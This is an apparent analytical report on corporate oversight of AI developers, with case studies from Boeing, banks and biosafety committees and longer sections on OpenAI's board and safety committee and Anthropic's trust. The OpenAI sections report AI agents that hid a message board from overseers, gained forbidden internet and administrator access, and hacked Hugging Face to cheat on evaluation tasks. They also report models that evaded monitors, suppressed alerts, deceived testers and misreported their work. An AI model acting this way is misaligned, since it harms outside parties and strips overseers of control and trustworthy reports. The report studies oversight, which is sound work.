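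Then, on January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a new 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. The plane landed safely, with eight people slightly hurt. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to open the panel for rivet repairs and had not put the bolts back. Nobody working there that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and the workers did not record the removal or arrange an inspection afterwards.

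Shareholders sued again, arguing that the directors had ignored dozens of warnings. The board had received reports about defective parts from the supplier that made the fuselage, repairs late in production, inexperienced staff and poor record-keeping. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. Directors are not legally liable merely because a general risk came true, and she found that most of these reports described general manufacturing risks that management was working on. Many had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

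*Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, quotes the court as agreeing with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Their law firm represented Boeing and its directors, so they have a reason to stress the ruling's praise for detailed reporting. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also describes the ruling as taking a narrower view of oversight claims than other recent cases.

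Together, the two rulings give directors a strong legal reason to set up a safety committee and read its reports, but a much weaker one to make sure the committee works. An AI company could satisfy a court with a committee that met often and received many documents, even if it never stopped anything dangerous.

Boeing's committee may still have been useful. Nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without it, and its members met within a day of the blowout and inspected the factory within two weeks. But Zurn's account suggests two weaknesses in this kind of oversight. First, reports that staff compile from company records can't include a job that nobody recorded. Second, some of the numbers were ambiguous. In December 2023, the committee heard that employees had filed fewer reports through a confidential channel for safety concerns than in the previous year, which could mean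 there were fewer problems or that people had become less willing to mention them.

Boeing also tested its inspectors by having staff leave objects in unfinished aircraft for them to find. A similar test would suit AI companies. Directors would learn more from the share of planted flaws that a developer's reviewers caught than from another report on the number of reviews.

### Risk managers and losses at banks

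Individual disasters can't show whether companies with stronger oversight do better on average. Banks offer a better chance to find out, because there are many of them, they publish similar accounts, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit most of them at once.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk managers were at each of the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. The index reflects, among other things, whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that person was, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher in 2006 had a lower risk of large losses during the financial crisis.

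Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) extended the study to cover 1995 to 2010 and published it in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013. Banks with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher index in one year tended to be followed by lower tail risk in the next. Tail risk here is a bank's average loss in share value on its worst 5% of trading days, which is 12 or 13 days in a normal year.

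Cautious banks may hire strong risk managers, so the managers might be a sign of caution and not its cause. To try to rule this out, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between banks, and controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives. The result also held when they checked whether past risk had affected later controls. These steps help, but they can't fully account for a change that affects risk management and risk at the same time. For example, if a bank replaced a reckless chief executive with a careful one, who then promoted the chief risk officer and sold the worst loans, the index would rise and risk would fall even if the risk officer did nothing.

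The index also mixes the board's committee with the bank's full-time staff, so it can't show what the committee contributed. In another study of the crisis, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than those where the officer reported to the chief executive. This also fits the idea that boards need their own source of information, though the same worry about cautious banks applies.

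Share prices measure losses to a bank's owners but leave out most of the harm to borrowers, taxpayers and people who lost their jobs. A risk manager who protects shareholders may therefore let a company take risks that mostly fall on others, and AI companies may have many such risks. Still, the research on banks is some of the best evidence that stronger oversight inside companies reduces large losses. It favours senior full-time staff with access to the board over a committee that meets a few times a year.

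### Committees for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. They agreed to postpone certain experiments until they had discussed the risks, which they did most famously at Asilomar in California in 1975. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had by then set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, issued guidelines for the research in 1976. Universities that took NIH money had to create institutional biosafety committees to review experiments locally. Each committee must have at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution.

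The arrangement resembles a system of AI oversight with a national body and a committee in each company. It had real power even though the national committee only advised. In 1980, Martin Cline, a researcher in California, tried gene therapy on patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. But the guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money and were voluntary for private companies. AI companies don't depend on government grants, so a government would need another way to put pressure on them.

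Laypeople did fairly well as overseers in one early case. When Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the work and appointed a panel of residents to study it. After hearing scientists on both sides, the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra precautions. This is modest evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that outsiders can't judge a technical project, though the panel had months to decide and could compare the arguments of scientists who disagreed publicly.

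From 1978, NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines as later experiments showed fewer dangers than people had feared. No known disaster has come from the kind of accidental new microbe that alarmed the biologists. The committees may deserve some credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the experiments might have been safe anyway. At least the committees didn't stop the field from growing.

The national committee's later work on gene therapy went worse. In 1995, it reviewed a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in which researchers planned to put a modified virus into patients' livers. Some members were worried, and the researchers agreed to inject the virus into an ordinary vein instead. The Food and Drug Administration later had them switch back to the liver, and nobody told the committee. In September 1999, an 18-year-old patient, Jesse Gelsinger, died four days after receiving the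 virus.

NIH then asked researchers who used similar viruses for their records. They reported 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had previously reported to NIH, although its rules required prompt reports. The committee overseeing these trials therefore had less than 6% of the reports it should have had, and even excellent scientists could have missed a pattern in the rest. The patients' illnesses, not the treatment, probably caused many of the events, but the committee could not have judged that without seeing the reports.

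The local committees have rarely been checked systematically. In 2004, the Sunshine Project, which campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of them for the minutes of their meetings. It reported that many refused or could produce little evidence of having met. The group was hardly neutral, and a committee that won't share its minutes may still do its job. But the group also uncovered a failure at Texas A&M University, where a worker caught brucellosis from a laboratory in 2006 and the university broke the law by not reporting it to the government. After the group obtained the records in 2007, the government suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens. The local committee, like a safety committee at an AI company, worked for the institution that disclosure would harm.

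### Internal audit as a separate source of information

Boeing's committee and the gene therapy committee both relied heavily on information from the people they oversaw. Many large companies deal with this problem through internal audit, a team of employees who report to the board instead of management and check whether the company's controls work. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should have such a team too.

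Schuett describes a common arrangement, the Three Lines Model. The first line is the staff who build and sell products, and they are responsible for managing the risks. The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who help and challenge those staff. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the daily work. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that conclusion, and might warn that the method behind it was flawed.

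Schuett suggests that auditors at an AI company could look at how staff choose which dangerous abilities to test for, whether the people who built a model also judged its results, and how well early tests predict later ones. They could also sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company would keep a promise to pause unsafe development. A pause would be very expensive, so the people deciding on one have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could also give worried engineers a way to raise concerns outside their own chain of command.

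The telecoms company WorldCom shows that this can work. In 2002, its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, noticed strange accounting entries. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit, but her team carried on and took its findings to the board's audit committee. The company soon admitted to about $3.8 billion in false accounting, and the board dismissed the chief financial officer. Even so, the oversight came close to failing, since Cooper normally reported to the man she was investigating and the fraud had gone on for more than a year.

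Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but as with the bank results, this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He also warns that senior managers can capture an audit team, that audits slow the company down, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can spot a bad practice. The last problem may be the worst for AI, because an accountant can compare a company's books with its bank statements, but no equivalent record exists of what a model would do when nobody is testing it. Auditors could still check many other things, such as whether a monitor was switched on or whether anyone investigated an alarm.

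Adding auditors doesn't always give a board better information. Schuett notes that boards can suffer from "assurance fatigue" when several groups send them uncoordinated reports. Important risks can also be missed because no group covers them. The White House accord of 2026 calls for both an internal team and an external auditor, so its signatories will need to decide what each will check.

### Whether AI companies can become highly reliable

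Many AI companies hope to proceed step by step, using weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe and pausing if the next step looks too dangerous. Arnold (2023) argues in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* that such a plan could fail even if the technical methods work, because the company might not pause.

Raymond Arnold bases this partly on his own experience as a manager. Careful work is slow and irritating, so staff who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules. The signs that it is time to stop work may be subtle, and people are bad at noticing facts that would force them to abandon a major plan. A pause leaves hundreds of employees with nothing obvious to do, and they may fear for their jobs and press for a restart. The best researchers can leave for a competitor with fewer restrictions. Arnold concludes that leaders should treat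 a culture of reliability as one of their top three priorities, though he says he may not be able to argue persuasively for so strong a claim.

If Arnold is right, a board's legal power to order a pause isn't enough. Before they need to use that power, directors should also ask what each team would do during a pause and whether it would still be paid. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, so pausing is possible, but a pause of a few weeks tests much less of Arnold's argument than the indefinite pause he has in mind.

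His evidence from other fields is weaker than the argument from incentives. He notes that researchers keep returning to a few examples of high reliability, mainly nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and airports. This could mean that high reliability is rare but, as he acknowledges, it could also mean that few people have looked for it. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations because they were already reliable. Without a similar study of organisations that had the same habits and still failed, nobody can tell which habits made the difference.

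Arnold also cites a hospital group in Iowa that reported a large fall in serious safety events over eight years. He worries that powerful AI could arrive sooner than that. But he doubts the hospitals' claims and doesn't know exactly what they were counting. Better evidence from medicine suggests that a narrow improvement can be much faster. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) studied 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, that adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters and authorised nurses to stop doctors who skipped a step. The typical unit's rate of bloodstream infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The study had no control group, and when hospitals in England tried a similar programme, infections also fell in units that hadn't yet started it, so the checklist probably caused only part of the improvement.

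Hospitals could make that improvement because they knew which infection they wanted to prevent and could count cases every month. An AI company can probably do the same for a specific problem, such as staff running tests without a monitor. Arnold wants something closer to a general habit of noticing dangers that nobody has listed. That would be much harder to build, and eight years may not be a pessimistic guess for it.

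Arnold's last example comes from a conversation with someone who had worked in a biological laboratory. Laboratories that run more dangerous experiments have to meet stricter standards, and this person said that staff tried to do as little safety work as they could get away with, while managers argued for the lowest classification. One person's account isn't enough to establish how common this is. Arnold also thinks it fairly likely that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, but that is disputed and wouldn't tell us much about the rules either way. The incentive he describes is still plausible. An AI company whose safeguards depend on how dangerous it judges a model to be has the same reason to choose a low classification, so an oversight body should check the classification before it checks the safeguards.

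Aviation, medicine and nuclear power also became safer partly by studying accidents and near misses. A plane crash leaves wreckage and recordings to study, and what investigators learn can be used to fix other planes. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, so their industry can learn from errors that hurt nobody. An AI company could copy this reporting system fairly easily, and the attack on Hugging Face has given companies one serious incident to study. But AI companies don't have decades of accidents to learn from, and they should avoid having to learn about the largest risks that way.

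## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee

Outsiders know more about the oversight of OpenAI than of any other frontier developer, largely because so much of it has gone wrong in public or ended up in court. In 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive and lost the struggle that followed. In 2024, a board committee gained the power to delay releases, and in 2025 two attorneys general secured the committee's power in agreements. In July 2026, the company's models attacked another company.

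In each episode, the overseers may have lacked information, support from people whose cooperation they needed, or the will to act. Which of these they lacked matters because a stronger veto doesn't help a director who is unaware of the problem.

### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Microsoft became the largest investor and built products on OpenAI's models, so the two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level.

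In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the test afterwards.

According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors found out about the test when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Sam Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had brought it up in the meeting. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when one director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork, only one had approval. Hagey relied on interviews, not sworn evidence.

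If her account is right, the directors mainly lacked information, since they could have objected to the test if somebody had told them about it. Nobody has linked the test to serious harm. It matters mostly because the directors learned that they could sit through a long meeting with the company's leaders without hearing that a partner had broken a safety rule.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023, the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Investors had no vote. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They announced, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They also removed Brockman as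 chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, but it heard about the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Staff had money at stake too, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By the end of Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

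Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

The directors failed because they lacked support. The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had the money and computers for the whole team to continue its work there. If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people built similar systems at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who cared only about safety could have had good reason to back down.

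The directors had also lost support by acting in secret. They had not prepared a public explanation, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. Toner later said that the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had known. She may have been right. A board in this position has to either consult others beforehand, knowing they may warn the chief executive, or surprise people whose help it will soon need.

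### What the directors and Altman's defenders said

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and Taylor and Summers supervised the work. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. After reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI announced these findings.

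Toner gave her account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Taylor and Summers replied in the *Economist* that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made the dismissal necessary. They pointed out that ChatGPT used a model that had already been available for months, and said Altman had been forthcoming with them.

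These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board might have no objection to any particular product and still decide that it cannot oversee safety if the chief executive gives it wrong information. Whether that counts as a safety concern depends partly on how the term is defined. The more important disagreement is over whether Altman misled the directors, which the published summary does not settle.

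Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and some of the people involved in the dismissal have since testified under oath. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo before the dismissal. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against each other. Many of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced.

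Sutskever's testimony supports both Toner's explanation of why the directors acted and the review's criticism that they had investigated too little. It is weaker evidence about Altman's conduct, because much of what Sutskever knew was second-hand.

Company boards remove powerful chief executives fairly often, usually without a revolt, so one failed dismissal does not show that they can't. This one might have succeeded if the directors had published examples, if no share sale had been pending, or if Microsoft had not offered the staff jobs. It also did not test whether directors can stop a dangerous model, because OpenAI's directors were not trying to block a release.

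### From advice to a power to delay

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, soon after Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. The two had led a team on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported Leike's complaint that OpenAI had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Taylor chaired the committee, and its other members were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June.

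Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee in August. According to OpenAI, the committee then also included technical experts from the company's staff. Such a group could help directors understand a model, but it would have had difficulty opposing a chief executive who was one of its members.

After a 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become independent, and the board agreed. Altman left the committee in September, Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised them regular technical reports on current and future models, reports on how models behaved after release, and meetings with safety staff. The committee would also approve the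 company's framework for deciding when a model is fit to launch.

Altman kept his seat on the full board, however, and the committee was to oversee launches "along with the full board". That left it unclear whether the committee could delay a model if most of the other directors disagreed.

### The agreement with California

OpenAI's effort to restructure began with Altman's dismissal and return, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024, the company proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. That October, the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The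 Foundation also received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion according to KPBS (2025).

The most exact public description of the committee's powers is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed with the office of the attorney general, Rob Bonta. It includes the committee's power to halt a release, the rule that only OpenAI's mission counts in safety decisions, and the chair's right to attend the company's board meetings. Its other main terms on the committee are these:

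- The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in both the development and the deployment of models.
- The chair may not be a director of the company, but must receive any safety information its board gets.
- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

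The approval right may be more valuable than the power to halt a release, because the committee can wait for the company to make its case instead of having to notice a problem in time. Since the right seems to cover development, it might also apply to restarting a paused training run. But the memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice" without explaining what that practice was, and OpenAI has not published the contract. The company had to give Bonta a copy, so he should know much more than the public about what needs approval.

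In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit went beyond "existential concerns" to the whole range of safety and security issues in widely used AI systems, which could include a chatbot that harms people's mental health. The committee had only four members at the time to cover all of this.

The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. If the committee needs more help, the nonprofit's board could insist on it, but most of that board's members also sit on the company's board.

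The agreement also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide the training.

Critics of the restructuring disagreed about how much it had preserved. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 dismissal could count as an attempt to do so, but its failure mostly supports his view. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original proposal.

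### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that on many other occasions it had asked for more data before its final review, and that waiting for the answers had caused a delay. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

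The company has deferred to the committee, so the committee has some real power, and a question can work almost as well as a veto if a release has to wait for the answer. But Kolter's testimony leaves out many details, and the public doesn't know which models were involved, how long they waited or what the company fixed in the meantime. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. Trying to stop a release worth billions of dollars while a competitor was about to launch would be a much harder test, and no public record shows that the committee has done this.

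Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain cites this answer as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the nonprofit as an overseer. That interpretation may read too much into an answer about research staff, but it fits with the apparent lack of anyone hired to help the committee.

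### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face followed two months of warnings inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain's review together give this sequence:

1. On May 12, during a training run, an AI agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a service that models used to install software. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began to use the service as a message board. They also found a way to reach the internet through it.
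2. In late May, an OpenAI team saw some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access, but did not grasp their significance.
3. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
4. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI's security team blocked the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The evaluations resumed, and by July 8 the agents had built a new board.
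5. On July 11, the agents used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for answers to the hacking tasks in the evaluation.
6. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its own agents to the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on July 16.

About six weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the break-in, long enough even for part-time directors to meet, question staff and order a stop. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. If they didn't, the committee probably didn't either, unless an employee had told it directly. No public record shows what the committee had heard.

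On this evidence, the failure was mainly one of information, and it began well below the board. The committee might still have reduced it by asking better questions. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later ran its newer monitors on the records and concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Directors could have asked for a list of the places where no monitor was running, even without knowing about a secret message board.

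A technical member might also have asked what the agents did when they were stuck. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents with an impossible task and no easy way to give up put their effort into finding a way to cheat.

A lack of will is harder to rule out. Staff let the evaluation continue in June and restarted the work in July before they understood what had gone wrong. Both decisions look bad now, but to judge them fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

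The only role in the incident that OpenAI has publicly described for the committee came after the attack. In July, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". In its August account of its findings, OpenAI promises clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting one, but does not mention the committee.

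### Pauses, releases and a cancelled model

OpenAI's next decisions were more cautious. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The pauses in training followed, then the restart on August 28 and the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. No public record shows whether the committee requested, approved or discussed the pauses or the restart.

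If the approval right works as the memorandum suggests, the committee presumably approved Astra's release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the company's case for releasing the model but no indication of the committee's view. Astra followed safety restrictions better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

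These two findings are difficult to weigh against each other. OpenAI had expanded monitoring after the July attack and was now releasing a model that was harder to monitor. The model's better behaviour might more than make up for that, but part of the evidence for it may come from reading the model's reasoning, and this evidence becomes less useful as the model learns to control its reasoning. A specialist committee could help a lot here, even if it only made the company explain how it would know if Astra had learned to hide bad behaviour.

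The committee also needed the whole record. OpenAI stressed that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another internal model from the same family found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential in a separate test. Both statements can be true, but a director who heard only the first would have had a more favorable impression.

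The case for blaming the committee is stronger when it comes to the company's Preparedness Framework, the April 2025 rules OpenAI uses to decide when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI labeled Astra "critical" without having added them. The company did not promise an update until August 2026, after the attack.

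Since 2024, the committee has been responsible for approving OpenAI's safety framework, and it was public knowledge that the framework was more than a year old. The missed update therefore looks more like a lack of attention or will than a lack of information. However, the framework calls for a review at least once a year, not necessarily a change, and the committee may have reviewed it privately and left it unchanged.

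In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and had sometimes misreported what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* noted that the company had also paused training of some of its most capable models again. In both reports, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explains the decision, and neither report mentions the Safety and Security Committee.

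Several explanations fit these facts. Managers may have cancelled the model before the committee had anything to decide. They may have expected the committee to refuse, in which case the committee influenced the decision without meeting. Or the committee may have refused in private and let the company announce the result. People outside OpenAI can't tell which is correct, so they can conclude that the company will sometimes give up a release, but not that the committee could force it to. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the date and subject of each request the committee makes, perhaps after a delay to protect security.

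### Paul Christiano's appointment

The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee on September 9. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He put the risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but said these estimates were subjective and did not come from a precise model.

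His main worry is that AI systems could soon do AI research without people, with each generation helping to build a more capable one. He also thinks that companies' practice of training agents to get as much reward as possible could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it did what the situation required.

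A company that wanted a compliant committee would be unlikely to choose someone who had just published those views. Critics of such appointments worry instead that a respected researcher makes the company look more trustworthy and then feels less free to criticise it. Christiano wrote that his decision was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Nobody outside OpenAI can yet judge his committee by that standard.

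Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's committee also means that the US government loses one of its best-qualified evaluators of advanced models. He is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates such models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself in that role from all model evaluations and from everything to do with OpenAI.

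Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. This matters because OpenAI had promised that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment seems to satisfy the version of the promise published by the Delaware Department of Justice, which calls for at least two directors who are not on the company's board. California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025. The Foundation did not claim that his appointment fulfils either version.

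Two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. Both run companies that are large enough customers of OpenAI to be listed on its website, which Not For Private Gain describes as a possible conflict of interest.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight" and that the attack was entirely foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also claimed the attack was only one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. No court has ruled on these allegations.

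OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had found. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, while OpenAI describes a lack of information, with unrecognised signals and missing monitors. Both could be right, because a company chooses how hard to look for problems. Evidence that managers understood the warnings and continued the tests to save time would support Bonta. His case would be weaker if the warnings never reached anyone with the authority to stop the tests.

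Bonta also wrote in his complaint that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If so, a committee that relies on reports from those monitors could again miss the incidents it most needs to hear about.

Under the memorandum, senior people from OpenAI are supposed to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, but he complained that the company had not answered his detailed questions. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively and would continue to do so. Press accounts of the lawsuit do not mention the committee. If the case reaches discovery, however, the state's lawyers could ask for the committee's minutes and every warning it received between May and July, and they could question Kolter under oath about what he did with the warnings.

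## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a particular release, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outsiders, chooses most of the company's directors and leaves the decisions to them. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs its board. The company set up the trust in 2023 and listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. The trust may therefore have to resist pressure from both outside investors and the founders.

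### How the trust works

The trust has five seats, and trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that company law pushes directors to favour stockholders, because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company, but most people whom its AI systems might harm have no contract with it. Anthropic hoped that the trust would be "a different kind of stockholder", one that took those people into account. The company wanted trustees to make sure, for example, that its leaders had a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before rushing to release them. It did not expect trustees to intervene in ordinary business.

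In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain the trust's legal form, which they helped to design. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so somebody else needs the right to enforce it. The trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. The trustees are therefore supposed to check the same company and stockholders that are best placed to hold them to their purpose.

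Trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs to protect customers' confidential information or when answering would take clearly unreasonable effort. The company must also warn the trust before taking certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include handing a sufficiently capable model to somebody else.

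Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That probably means blocking them through the directors it elects, because Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026).

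### From one seat to a majority

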